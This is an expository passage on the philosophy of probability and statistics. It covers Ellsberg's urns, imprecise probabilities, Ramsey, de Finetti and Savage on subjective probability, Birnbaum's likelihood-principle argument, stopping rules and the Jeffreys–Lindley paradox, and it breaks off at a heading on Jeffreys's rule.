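In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns much like a pair that Keynes had used to illustrate weight. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer to draw from the known urn whether they are betting on red or on black. No single credence explains both preferences. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to one. Ellsberg had only questioned people informally, but later experimenters found the same pattern.

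Howard Raiffa, one of the Harvard Bayesians, answered that people can toss a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on, which gives them an even chance of winning whatever the unknown urn contains. This is a good reply if they may choose the colour, but someone offered only a bet on red can't use it.

The philosopher Isaac Levi, in 1974, and the statistician Peter Walley, in 1991, developed theories of imprecise probability, in which a person can have a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. Someone who knows nothing about Ellsberg's unknown urn could give red the whole range from 0 to 1. If they judge each bet by the worst case in the range, they will prefer the known urn for both colours. Walley also interpreted the lower end of a range as the most that someone would pay for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens, and the upper end as the least for which they would sell one.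 This fits Keynes's underwriters, whose premiums set an upper limit on the risk but do not measure it. Ranges can also represent probabilities that we can't rank, since a range from 0.3 to 0.6 is neither higher nor lower than one from 0.4 to 0.5.

Defenders of ranges can also argue that assigning a probability of exactly 0.5 sometimes implies more than the evidence supports. Suppose 1,000 unrelated urns each contain an unknown mixture of red and black balls. Someone who gives red a probability of 0.5 in each urn, and treats the urns as independent, must be about 95% sure that drawing one ball from each will produce between 469 and 531 red balls. This confident prediction rests on no evidence about any of the urns. A Bayesian can avoid it by denying that the urns are independent, but then needs a prior for how they are related.

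The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed measuring weight by the width of a range. Peden, who defends the proposal, subtracts the width from 1. If we know nothing about the urn, the range is 0 to 1 and the weight is zero. If 1,000 draws narrow the range to between 0.47 and 0.53, the weight is 0.94.

On this measure, new evidence can reduce weight, which Keynes thought impossible. Peden takes an example from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Before a poker player looks at her cards, the probability that she has a straight flush is exactly 40 in 2,598,960. Once we have seen her expression, heard her voice and remembered how often she bluffs, we may be unable to give an exact figure. Weatherson concludes that the weight has fallen, and Peden agrees. But we have more evidence than before, and that is what Keynes meant by weight. Our conclusion has only become less precise, so the width of a range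 is at best a rough guide to weight.

Using ranges doesn't free us from choosing priors either. If we allow every possible prior for the urn, some will hardly change after 1,000 draws. For example, a prior equivalent to having already seen a million balls, 1% of them white, still gives white a probability of about 0.01 after 500 white and 500 black draws. The range therefore never narrows much. If we allow only priors equivalent to two earlier draws, the range narrows to between 0.499 and 0.501, but we then have to justify excluding the others.

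### When information widens the range

Imprecise probabilities can also become less precise when we learn something, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and draws a ball, either black or white, from an urn we know nothing else about. We give heads a probability of 0.5 and white a range from 0 to 1. The friend doesn't show us either result but truthfully tells us whether they "match", meaning heads with white or tails with black.

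If the probability of white is p, the probability of heads and white is p/2, and the probability of tails and black is (1 − p)/2. These add up to 1/2, so after we hear that the results match, the probability of heads is p. But p could be anything from 0 to 1, so we no longer have a definite credence about a coin we know is fair. If we hear that the results don't match, the probability of heads is 1 − p, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. We therefore know beforehand that either answer will leave us without a precise credence in heads.

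This seems wrong, and it affects decisions. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected value with precise credences would never pay to avoid free information. Under some rules for imprecise probabilities, people may pay to avoid it. Bradley defends imprecise probabilities against this objection in a thesis on scientific uncertainty and decision making. One possible defence is that, once we know the results match, the coin landed heads only if the ball is white, and we know nothing about the ball. That explains why the range widens, but it is still strange that opposite answers have the same effect.

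A more practical difficulty is that a range can include both probabilities that favour an action and probabilities that count against it. Suppose a flood barrier costs £3 million and would prevent £10 million of damage in a flood. On average, it is worth building if the probability of a flood is above 0.3. If all we know is that the probability is between 0.1 and 0.6, we can't tell from this calculation whether to build it.

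People can add a rule for choosing, but they have to decide which one. Suppose our range for the probability of white is 0.2 to 0.8, and we can take a £100 bet on white, a £100 bet on black, or a certain £45. Levi's rule allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. It forbids the £45, since at every probability in the range one of the bets is worth at least £50. Walley's more permissive rule forbids an option only if some single alternative is better throughout the range. It allows the £45, because either bet could be worth as little as £20. A cautious person who compares the worst cases has to take the £45. Bradley discusses both rules and their use in climate policy, reaches "largely negative" conclusions, and thinks decisions under such severe uncertainty are bound to be difficult.

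Keynes was happy to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella, but that would be a poor way to decide whether to build a flood barrier. A planner who insists on a single credence and chooses 0.35 will build it, while a colleague who chooses 0.25 will not. If the evidence supports only the range from 0.1 to 0.6, it gives neither of them a reason to prefer their own number.

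## The subjective Bayesian case

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, took up Keynes's challenge to find a way to measure probabilities. He could not perceive the logical relations that Keynes described and suspected that other people couldn't either, so he set out to measure people's beliefs instead.

Ramsey measured the strength of a belief by how far someone would act on it rather than by how strongly they felt it, because we feel almost nothing about the things we take for granted. Suppose a man at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road but isn't sure, and he sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. He would lose two hours by taking the wrong road. If the longest he would spend going to ask is half an hour, he is treating the risk of a mistake as equivalent to a quarter of that loss. His credence that he has the wrong road is therefore 0.25, and his credence that he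 has the right one is 0.75.

Bets in money are a simpler version of this. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. A woman's credence in rain is the price, in pounds, at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare finding this price to sharing a cake by letting one child cut and the other choose. She names a price, and somebody else then decides whether she has to buy the ticket or sell it. If she thinks the ticket is worth 60p, she may have to sell it for too little if she names 50p, or pay too much if she names 70p.

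The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the same idea independently in the 1920s. *Some philosophical reflections on de Finetti's thought* connects it to the American physicist P. W. Bridgman, who wanted scientists to define quantities by the operations that measure them. Defining a credence by bets doesn't require a frequency, because people can bet on a single horse race, or on a coin that has already landed if they haven't seen the result.

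### A loss whatever happens

Suppose the woman would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for £1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she gets £1 back and loses 20p whatever the weather. If her price for each ticket were 40p, the bookmaker would buy both from her for 80p, and she would again lose 20p. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to £1. Ramsey wrote that such a person could have "a book made against him", and philosophers now call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

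A bookmaker can also exploit mistakes about conditional probabilities. Ramsey measured these by bets that count only if some condition holds, which he says people often made in the eighteenth century. Suppose the woman's credence in rain is 0.5, and her credence that her train will be late, given rain, is 0.4. Her credence in rain and a late train together should then be 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, but she says 0.3. The bookmaker makes three bets with her:

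- He sells her, for 30p, a ticket worth £1 if it rains and the train is late.
- He buys from her, for 40p, a ticket worth £1 if the train is late, on the understanding that she returns the 40p if it doesn't rain.
- He buys from her, for 20p, a ticket worth 40p if it rains.

She thinks each bet is fair, but together they cost her 10p whether the day is dry, it rains and the train is late, or it rains and the train is on time. Pawitan and Lee credit Ramsey and de Finetti with proving the general result that someone's betting rates allow a sure loss if and only if they break the laws of probability. Rates that don't allow a sure loss are called coherent.

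The tickets on rain and on no rain are together worth exactly £1, so a woman who would pay £1.20 for the pair puts two values on the same thing, depending on its description. Ramsey thought this absurd in itself, so the argument does not depend on a bookmaker taking her money.

However, the argument proves only that credences should be consistent, not that they should be accurate. Someone in a wet city who always prices rain at 1p and no rain at 99p is coherent, because no set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss whatever the weather. She will still steadily lose money to anyone who knows the climate.

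The bets so far also concern only her beliefs at one time. Ramsey thought it obvious that after she observes rain, her credence in a late train should equal her earlier credence in a late train given rain. Bayesians follow this rule when they use Bayes' theorem to learn from data. But Ramsey noted that learning a fact might, for psychological reasons, upset a person's whole system of beliefs.

We can extend the argument to cover her plans. Suppose her credence in a late train given rain is still 0.4, but she plans to raise her credence in a late train to 0.6 if it rains. A bookmaker who knows this buys the conditional ticket from her for 40p now and sells it back to her for 60p if it rains. He also sells her, for 10p, a ticket worth 20p if it rains. She loses 10p either way. But he can't do this to someone who changes her mind in a way that neither of them foresaw.

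### Buying and selling prices

People usually want more for a ticket than they would pay for it, so they do not bet at a single rate. Ramsey admitted that some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, and that the offer of a bet can change a person's opinion. He claimed only that his theory was approximately true, like Newton's mechanics. De Finetti, whom Pawitan and Lee quote, called exact values a "very fruitful" fiction, because we need exact numbers to do mathematics even when our premises and conclusions are rough.

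This is a reasonable defence if the complaint is that people's prices are unsteady, since all measurements have errors. It does not answer Keynes's view that in some cases there is no exact value to approximate. Suppose a man would pay at most 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and would sell one for no less than 60p. His prices for a £1 ticket on no rain are the same. Buying both tickets would cost him at most 80p, and selling both would bring him at least £1.20, so nobody can make him lose for certain. His prices are the ends of a range of probabilities, as in Walley's theory. The sure-loss argument leads to a single number only if we assume that he must be willing to buy and sell at the same price.

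### Savage's axioms

Money is a poor measure of what people want, so a better theory would work out their values and credences together, and Ramsey sketched how to do this. Suppose a woman would rather go to Rome than York, and would rather go to York than stay at home. If she is indifferent between York for certain and a fair coin toss between Rome and home, York is halfway between home and Rome on her scale of value. If she is also indifferent between York and a bet that gives her Rome if a particular horse wins and home if it loses, her credence that the horse will win is one half. If she were instead indifferent between the bet and a prize three quarters of the way from home to Rome on that scale, her credence would be 0.75.

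Leonard Savage worked out a full theory of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Pawitan and Lee credit him with combining Ramsey and de Finetti's subjective probability with the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had built for gambles with known probabilities. This description is accurate for the finished mathematics, but Ramsey had already derived both probability and utility from preferences.

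Savage described a choice by listing the possible states of the world and what each available act would lead to in each state. In a horse race, the states are the possible winners, the acts are bets, and the consequences are winnings. He stated seven axioms about a person's preferences between acts. For example, she must be able to compare any two acts, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. If she would rather bet on one horse than another for a prize of £100, she must make the same choice for £200. Savage could therefore infer which horse she thinks more likely to win, separately from how much she wants the money.

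Savage's most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event does not happen, a person's preference between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are. Suppose three horses are racing, and she would rather have a bet that pays £100 if A wins than one that pays £100 if B wins. If both bets also paid £100 if C wins, she should still prefer the one that includes A.

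Savage illustrated the principle with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without knowing. Pawitan and Lee object that this example really illustrates the simpler rule of preferring an act that is better in every state.

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all seven axioms behaves as if she had one exact set of probabilities, put a numerical value (a utility) on each consequence, and always chose the act with the highest expected utility. She need not be aware of doing this.

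Keynes's objection still applies to Savage's axioms, which assume that a person can compare any two acts. In *The Bayesian Way*, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) still base Bayesian inference on axioms of this sort. They assume that every event is exactly as likely as some "standard event", such as drawing a white ball from an urn with a known share of white balls, which serves as a unit of measurement. Keynes would have denied that every event has such a match, so the precision of the resulting credences comes partly from the axioms.

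Many people also break the sure-thing principle. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais presented two choices, which we can describe as a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets:

| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| II | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| III | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| IV | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

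Most people prefer I to II, because I is certain, but prefer IV to III. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in I as in II, and the same in III as in IV, so they should not affect either choice. Without them, the two choices are identical. The economists Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow, all future Nobel laureates, made the popular choices, and so did Savage. He later switched from IV to III and wrote that he had "corrected an error". As Pawitan and Lee point out, the principle requires only that the two choices match, so he could equally have switched from I to II.

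Savage meant his axioms as a guide to consistent choice, so people don't refute them by choosing differently. It is a bigger problem that some careful people understand the axioms and still want to violate them. Ellsberg found several such people, including Savage, when he asked about his urns. Savage's theorem gives someone a reason to have precise credences only if she accepts the axioms.

### “Probability does not exist”

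De Finetti went further than Ramsey, who suggested that logicians and statisticians might be using the word "probability" for different things. In the preface to his 1970 work *Theory of Probability*, quoted in the reference entry *De Finetti, Bruno*, he wrote that "probability does not exist". The entry explains that he put probability in the same category as fate and the aether, the substance that physicists once thought carried light. He accepted that people have credences, but thought that nothing in the world makes a credence correct. In *Probabilism* (de Finetti, 1989), the English translation of a 1931 essay, he argued that no experience can prove a person's probability right or wrong. If someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7, neither rain nor a dry day would prove that number right or wrong.

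De Finetti's view makes it hard to say what scientists mean by a drug's unknown improvement rate. He addressed this problem with the idea of exchangeable events. A person regards a series of events as exchangeable if her probability for any sequence of results depends only on how many successes it contains, not on their order.

Suppose someone is about to toss a bent coin twice. She gives a probability of 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, 1/6 to heads then tails, and 1/6 to tails then heads. The tosses are exchangeable for her, because the two mixed orders are equally probable. Her credence in heads on the first toss is 1/3 + 1/6, or 1/2. If she sees a head, her credence in a second head becomes 1/3 ÷ 1/2, or 2/3. She has learned from the first toss without mentioning the coin's bias. Bayes would have got the same numbers by supposing that the coin has an unknown probability of heads, with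 a uniform prior.

De Finetti proved that such a translation is always possible if the person regards the events as exchangeable however long the series continues. Her credences are then the same as if the events were independent, each with the same unknown chance of success, θ, and she had a prior for θ. Her probability for a particular sequence with *k* successes in *n* trials is the average of θᵏ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over that prior. In the drug trial, a uniform prior gives a probability of 1/2,860 to each order of nine improvements and three failures. She must be certain that the share of successes would eventually settle at some value, and the prior describes her beliefs about that value. So she can use talk of an unknown frequency as a convenient summary of her beliefs about patients.

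The condition that the series could continue is important. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one white and one black. The two possible orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But if the first ball is white, the second must be black, and no fixed chance θ, known or unknown, would have that effect.

Fienberg notes that the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had described exchangeability earlier, under the name "permutability", but did not develop it as de Finetti did. In *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, Galavotti considers exchangeability essential to the success of the subjective view, which became credible to statisticians only once it could connect degrees of belief with frequencies.

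The theorem still requires a judgement about the trial. A frequentist assumes that the researchers treated all twelve patients under the same conditions, while a follower of de Finetti judges that the order of the patients doesn't matter. Both would be wrong to ignore the order if the doctors had doubled the dose after the third patient and only the last nine had improved.

### Consistent but absurd beliefs

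De Finetti accepted that a coherent person can believe ridiculous things. He imagined a numerologist who gives a probability of 9/10 to the number 7 coming up in a lottery draw and 8/10 to the number 39. To be coherent, the numerologist must give at least 7/10 to both coming up, because the probability that at least one fails to come up can't be more than 1/10 + 2/10. If he does, he satisfies the laws of probability. De Finetti was willing to call the numerologist crazy but saw no sense in saying he was in error. He compared him to someone who thinks castor oil is the most delicious drink in the world.

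Ramsey had a better answer. He agreed that we can't derive our initial beliefs from the laws of probability, and pointed out that we can't derive our premises from ordinary logic either. But he thought we also want our beliefs to fit the facts, so he proposed judging the habits that produce them. If someone always infers that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, his best credence in that conclusion is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. By this standard the numerologist has a bad habit, since the numbers he is confident about seldom come up.

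Ramsey thus used frequencies to judge credences, although he did not need them to define credence. His standard is hard to apply to a single opinion, because we have to decide which habit the opinion came from. He later gave the example of a red-haired man of 60, in which the general death rate at that age suggests one expectation, but the only twenty red-haired men of 60 he has known all lived to 70, which suggests another. He had no rule for choosing between the two expectations.

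### Other people's probabilities

Frequentists object that a scientific result should not depend on who reports it. In 1981 the philosopher J. M. Ryder applied the sure-loss argument to people who disagree. Suppose John gives an event a probability of 0.25 and Patrick gives it 0.15. Alice can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens from Patrick for $15 and sell it to John for $25, making $10 whatever happens. Pawitan and Lee suggest that scientists who work closely together are incoherent as a group if their probabilities differ, and that this may explain why scientists keep personal opinions out of formal assessments of evidence.

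That is a weak reason for keeping them out. John and Patrick are each consistent, and they are certain to lose only if we count their money together. They could also avoid this loss by agreeing on any number, even a wildly inaccurate one.

Savage answered the wider objection by arguing that people with different opinions will usually move closer to agreement when they see enough evidence, although he accepted that some reasonable people would still disagree at the end of a research programme. He also thought the frequentist alternative was circular, because any real series of repetitions only approximates an endless one, and frequentists need probability theory to say how good the approximation is.

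On the subjective view, any proposition can have a probability, including one about Keynes's European war. A person's credence must be consistent with her other credences, and she must revise it on new evidence as her earlier conditional credences require. She does not have to show that her starting credences were right, and Ramsey thought it meaningless to ask which starting credences are logically justified. This makes it hard for her to persuade anyone else to adopt her probability.

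## Whether the same data can be different evidence

Two frequentists can calculate different p-values from the same data if they planned their trials differently, while two Bayesians who start with the same prior and see the same data must reach the same posterior.

In the drug trial, nine of twelve patients improved, and the p-value of 0.073 is based on the researchers having planned to treat twelve. Suppose they had instead planned to continue until three patients had failed to improve, and the third failure was the twelfth patient. A result would then be at least as favourable to the drug if the third failure came at the twelfth patient or later, which means that the first eleven patients included at most two failures. Eleven patients can produce 2,048 patterns, of which one has no failures, 11 have one and 55 have two. The p-value is therefore 67/2048, or about 0.033. With a 5% limit,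 the researchers would now reject the null hypothesis, although every patient's response was the same.

The change of plan makes no difference to a Bayesian. Under the original plan, the probability of the result is 220 × θ⁹ × (1−θ)³. Under the new one it is 55 × θ⁹ × (1−θ)³, because the last patient must be a failure and the other two failures can come anywhere among the first eleven. The constants 220 and 55 cancel in Bayes' theorem. With a uniform prior, the probability that the improvement rate exceeds one half is 0.954 under both plans.

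### The likelihood principle

Under the likelihood principle, two results are the same evidence about θ if their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor that does not depend on θ. Bayesians who choose their prior without regard to the trial's design follow this principle automatically. P-values violate it because they also depend on results that did not occur, and the design determines which results were possible.

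In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that frequentists should accept the likelihood principle too, because it follows from two other principles that many of them already held. Savage called Birnbaum's paper "a landmark in statistics".

Birnbaum called one of his premises conditionality. The British statistician David Cox had illustrated the idea in 1958 with an example in which a coin toss decides whether we measure something with a precise instrument or a very imprecise one. Once we know that we used the imprecise instrument, it seems absurd to report an average of the two instruments' error rates. Under conditionality, the result is the same evidence as if we had chosen that instrument without tossing a coin.

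The other premise, sufficiency, is that two results of one experiment are the same evidence about θ if they differ only in a detail that carries no information about θ.

To apply Birnbaum's argument to the drug trial, suppose the researchers toss a coin. If it lands heads, they treat twelve patients, and if it lands tails, they treat patients until the third failure.

1. By conditionality, heads followed by nine improvements and three failures is the same evidence as that result from an ordinary twelve-patient trial.
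2. If we know only that there were nine improvements and three failures, the probability that the coin landed heads is 220/(220 + 55), or 0.8, whatever θ is. The coin therefore carries no further information about θ. By sufficiency, the result is the same evidence after heads as after tails.
3. By conditionality again, the result after tails is the same evidence as that result from a trial planned to stop at the third failure.

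So the two plans give the same evidence, and the argument works for any pair of results with proportional likelihoods.

P-values can't satisfy both premises, conditionality and sufficiency. Researchers who report 0.073 after heads and 0.033 after tails respect conditionality, but they violate sufficiency by drawing different conclusions from equivalent results. If they reported the average, 0.053, in both cases, they would violate conditionality by taking account of a trial they did not run.

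### Challenges to the proof

Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, objects that Birnbaum's steps can't be combined. On her reading, conditionality requires using only the plan the researchers carried out. The two results count as the same only in an analysis that averages over the coin toss, which conditionality forbids.

Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of “On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle”*, replies that Mayo is describing Cox's advice. Birnbaum's principle requires only that the conclusion be the same with the coin toss as without it, and does not specify which analysis to use. Dawid agrees that the likelihood principle does not follow from sufficiency and Cox's advice, but thinks this does not affect Birnbaum's theorem. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, add that Mayo has also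 changed sufficiency. In her version, a method must give the same output for both results, but the researcher may then draw different conclusions by using another method.

Evans (2013) raises a different objection in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*. Birnbaum's argument is a chain, and some relations do not carry along a chain. For example, 2 shares a factor above 1 with 6, and 6 shares one with 3, but 2 and 3 share none. Evans describes an experiment to which we can apply a general form of conditionality in two ways. In the first, the estimate of θ is right half the time if θ is 1 and three quarters of the time if θ is 2. In the second, it is right one third and five sixths of the time. A frequentist would hardly call the two versions equivalent, although conditionality links each to the original experiment.

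Peña and Berger accept that this example is awkward for frequentists, but they deny that it breaks the proof. If "the same evidence" means that people should draw identical conclusions, then whenever A is the same evidence as B, and B is the same evidence as C, A must be the same evidence as C. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, have since used Lean, a program that verifies proofs, to check the mathematics for finite experiments. They confirm that the general form of conditionality implies the likelihood principle even without sufficiency. In their view, the open question is whether we should represent conditionality as a requirement to draw identical conclusions.

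The proof therefore seems sound, but a frequentist can reject a premise. Dawid calls this logically respectable but says it "reeks of adhockery". That is too harsh, because a frequentist has a reason to reject sufficiency in the form Birnbaum needs. The coin provides no information about the drug, but it determines how often the researchers' test would have gone wrong, and frequentists think this affects the strength of the evidence. That reason won't persuade someone who already thinks error rates are irrelevant, so the theorem is unlikely to change either side's mind.

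According to Mayo, Birnbaum later rejected the likelihood principle because it gave no control over the probability of misleading conclusions, and in 1975 he called it a "monster". He ended up accepting it only for comparisons between two exact hypotheses chosen in advance.

Many working Bayesians don't follow it strictly either. Peña and Berger note that some standard priors violate it because they depend on the experiment's design. In *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian—frequentist via media*, Martin (2023) found that 37 of the 45 papers in the 2022 volume of the journal *Bayesian Analysis* gave significant attention to how their methods perform in repeated use.

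### Stopping when the result looks good

The argument over plans is most serious when researchers can watch the results arrive and stop when they like. Suppose a researcher is measuring an effect that is zero. If she tests once at the 5% level, she has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis. If she tests after each of five equal batches of data and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, her chance rises to about 14%, and with ten batches it is about 19%. If she is willing to continue indefinitely, she is certain to reject the null hypothesis eventually, because results at widely separated sample sizes are almost independent and each gives her another chance.

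Mayo imagines such a researcher stopping after 169 observations. A frequentist thinks it would be misleading for this researcher to report the same p-value that someone who had planned on 169 from the start would report. The low p-value is poor evidence of an effect, since the researcher was bound to get one even if there was none. Cox thought this example was enough to refute the likelihood principle. Frequentists can still allow several looks at the data, as in many clinical trials, if the researchers set stricter limits in advance.

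Bayesians answer that an experimenter's private intentions are not data. Suppose two colleagues run the drug trial together. One intends to stop after twelve patients and the other after the third failure, but they never discuss it. The twelfth patient is the third failure, so they both stop. They have the same records, and it is hard to believe that one has stronger evidence than the other. A p-value also depends on what the researchers would have done if the results had been different, which they may not know.

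The frequentist can reply that a stopping rule need not be private. If researchers write it in a protocol, it is as much a fact about the trial as the precision of the instruments. This is a good reply when there is a protocol, but it does not settle which p-value the two colleagues should report.

A Bayesian also has some protection against being misled. Suppose the researcher will stop when her data are at least 20 times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. All the series of results that would make her stop have a total probability of at most 1 under the alternative. Each is at most 1/20 as probable under the null hypothesis, so if the null hypothesis is true, her chance of ever getting such a result is at most 5%, however long she continues.

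This protection depends on treating the null hypothesis as a serious possibility. Suppose she instead uses a flat prior for the effect, which gives no probability to an effect of exactly zero. For normally distributed measurements, her 95% credible interval has the same limits as the usual confidence interval, so she can keep collecting data until it excludes zero. She won't think this is a mistake, because she never believed the effect might be exactly zero. But a reader who thinks the drug may well do nothing has good reason to ask when she decided to stop.

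### A significant result that favours the null hypothesis

A researcher who samples until p falls below 0.05 may need a very large sample, and in a sample that large, a p-value of 0.05 can support the null hypothesis. This is called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, after Harold Jeffreys and the British statistician Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957.

Suppose *n* measurements vary normally around an unknown effect θ, with a known standard deviation σ. The null hypothesis is that θ is exactly zero. Under the alternative, θ has a normal prior centred on zero, with standard deviation τ. The usual test statistic, z, is the average of the measurements divided by its standard error, σ/√n.

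If the null hypothesis is true, the average varies around zero with variance σ²/n. If the alternative is true, the average also varies because θ does, so its variance is τ² + σ²/n. The Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is the height of the null hypothesis's curve at the observed average, divided by the height of the alternative's curve. If we write r for nτ²/σ², this comes to

B = √(1 + r) × exp(−(z²/2) × r/(1 + r)).

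With even prior odds, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis is B/(1 + B). In the table, τ equals σ, so r equals *n*, and z is always 1.96, which makes the two-sided p-value 0.05.

| Measurements | Observed average ÷ σ | Bayes factor for the null | Posterior probability of the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.620 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 4.64 | 0.82 |
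| 10,000 | 0.020 | 14.7 | 0.94 |

In the last row, a frequentist using the 5% limit rejects the null hypothesis, while the Bayesian is 94% sure that it is true. The observed average is only 0.02σ from zero. That is further than we would usually expect under the null hypothesis, but the result is even less probable under the alternative, which spreads its probability over effects as large as 2σ in either direction and so gives little to effects this close to zero. In the formula, the exponential term settles near 0.147 as *n* grows, while the square root keeps increasing.

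The result therefore depends heavily on τ. Making τ ten times larger raises the posterior probability of the null hypothesis after 100 measurements from 0.60 to 0.94. As τ grows without limit, this probability approaches 1, whatever the value of z. So a Bayesian can't use an extremely wide prior to express ignorance about the size of the effect, because that would amount to deciding for the null hypothesis in advance. A narrower prior can lower the probability of the null hypothesis, but when z is 1.96, no normal prior centred on zero can bring it below 0.32, so by this standard a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence at any sample size.

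The paradox also requires a prior that gives substantial probability to one exact value, the point null. If we use only the smooth part of the prior, the probability that the effect is negative is about 0.026 with 100 measurements and 0.025 with 10,000. These are almost exactly the one-sided p-value, so the conflict disappears.

Whether the lump is reasonable depends on the subject. A physical theory may predict that a difference is exactly zero, as Einstein's did for the falling Earth and Moon. But few people would believe that two different drugs have exactly the same effect. Someone comparing drugs may instead want to know whether the difference is too small to matter, and the schools mostly agree on that question. In the last row of the table, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 0.04σ. If only effects above 0.05σ matter, both a Bayesian and a frequentist would conclude that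 this effect doesn't matter.

Frequentists can also blame the conflict on the fixed 5% limit. With 10,000 measurements, a test can use a much stricter limit and still detect small effects, which removes much of the conflict in practice. But a frequentist who chooses the limit this way has to consider which effects are worth detecting, and a Bayesian choosing τ has to consider how large the effects are likely to be.

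### Berger's conditional error rates

Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, tries to find a number that all three men could report. He begins with ten measurements and a z of 2.3. Fisher would report a p-value of 0.021, while Jeffreys, using even odds and a conventional prior, would give the null hypothesis a posterior probability of 0.28. Neyman, having chosen a type I error rate of 5% in advance, would report 5%, and would report the same if z were 2.9.

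Berger's solution is to calculate error rates only over results that are as informative as the one that occurred. Suppose two measurements each independently equal θ plus 1 or θ minus 1, with equal probability. If they differ, θ is halfway between them. If they are the same, we guess that θ is 1 below them, and we are right half the time. The method is right 75% of the time overall, but someone who has seen the measurements should report 100% if they differ and 50% if they are the same.

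Berger applies this to tests by grouping results that are equally strong evidence, as measured by their p-values. Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is −1 under the null hypothesis and +1 under the alternative. A measurement of +1 has a p-value of 0.023 against the null hypothesis. A measurement of −1 is equally strong evidence against the alternative, so Berger groups the two results. If the null hypothesis is true, −1 is 7.4 times as probable as +1, so among repetitions that give one of these two results, the test rejects the null hypothesis about 12% of the time. Berger would report this figure, which is also the posterior probability that a Bayesian with even prior odds would give the null hypothesis.

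Berger argues that Fisher, Neyman and Jeffreys would each have found something to like in the test. It uses p-values to measure the strength of evidence, as Fisher wanted. Its error rates are valid in repeated use, as Neyman required, and match Jeffreys's posterior probabilities. Because these error rates do not depend on the stopping rule, researchers could look at the data after every observation without a penalty.

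But frequentists could group the results differently and get other error rates. Berger rejects several other groupings because they give unreasonable answers, and says a chief attraction of his own is that it always matches the Bayesian result. That is a weaker reason for preferring his grouping if you doubt the Bayesian result.

Fisher would also have disliked having to specify an alternative hypothesis. When none is specified, Berger offers a lower limit on the error rate, which is 29% for a p-value of 0.05 and 11% for 0.01. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Ronald Christensen still thought the proposal had little to do with Fisher's kind of testing apart from its use of p-values. Christensen regards such testing as a check on whether a model fits, with no rival hypothesis.

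If the alternative covers a range of effects, the Bayes factor requires a prior for their size, so the choice of τ matters as much as it did in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Berger's error rates also match posterior probabilities only if the prior odds are even. If the null hypothesis is true 99 times in 100, as for the new drugs discussed earlier, its posterior probability after a measurement of +1 is 93%, while Berger's error rate is still 12%.

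## Where priors come from and when they stop mattering

Bayesians have to start from a prior, and the objection that has hurt them most is that their choice of prior is arbitrary.

The oldest way to choose a prior is the principle of indifference, which says to treat possibilities as equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. For a quantity that varies continuously, this seems to require a uniform prior, but as we saw with Fisher's angle, a prior that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. Fisher also illustrated the change of scale with men running 100 yards. Suppose all we know about a runner is that he will take between 10 and 20 seconds. If equal intervals of time are equally probable, he has a one in three chance of finishing within 13⅓ seconds. His average speed must be between 5 and 10 yards a second, and a time of 13⅓ seconds corresponds to 7.5, the middle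 of that range. If equal intervals of speed are equally probable, his chance is therefore one half. The answers differ because equal steps in time are unequal steps in speed. Slowing from 10 to 11 seconds lowers his average speed by 0.9 yards a second, while slowing from 19 to 20 lowers it by only 0.26. The example of density and specific volume, which Keynes discussed before Ramsey used it against him, works the same way.

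Bayes may have escaped this objection. Aldrich (2008), in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem*, notes that the historians of statistics A. W. F. Edwards and Stephen Stigler think the argument in the Scholium protects the uniform prior for a rate. Bayes assumed that every possible count of successes is equally probable, and a count stays the same whether we describe the drug by its improvement rate θ or by Fisher's angle. With two patients, a uniform prior for the rate gives a probability of 1/3 each to none, one or both improving, whereas a uniform prior for the angle gives 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. Bayes's assumption therefore singles out the rate scale, but a critic can still ask why ignorance should make the counts equally probable.

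### Jeffreys's rule

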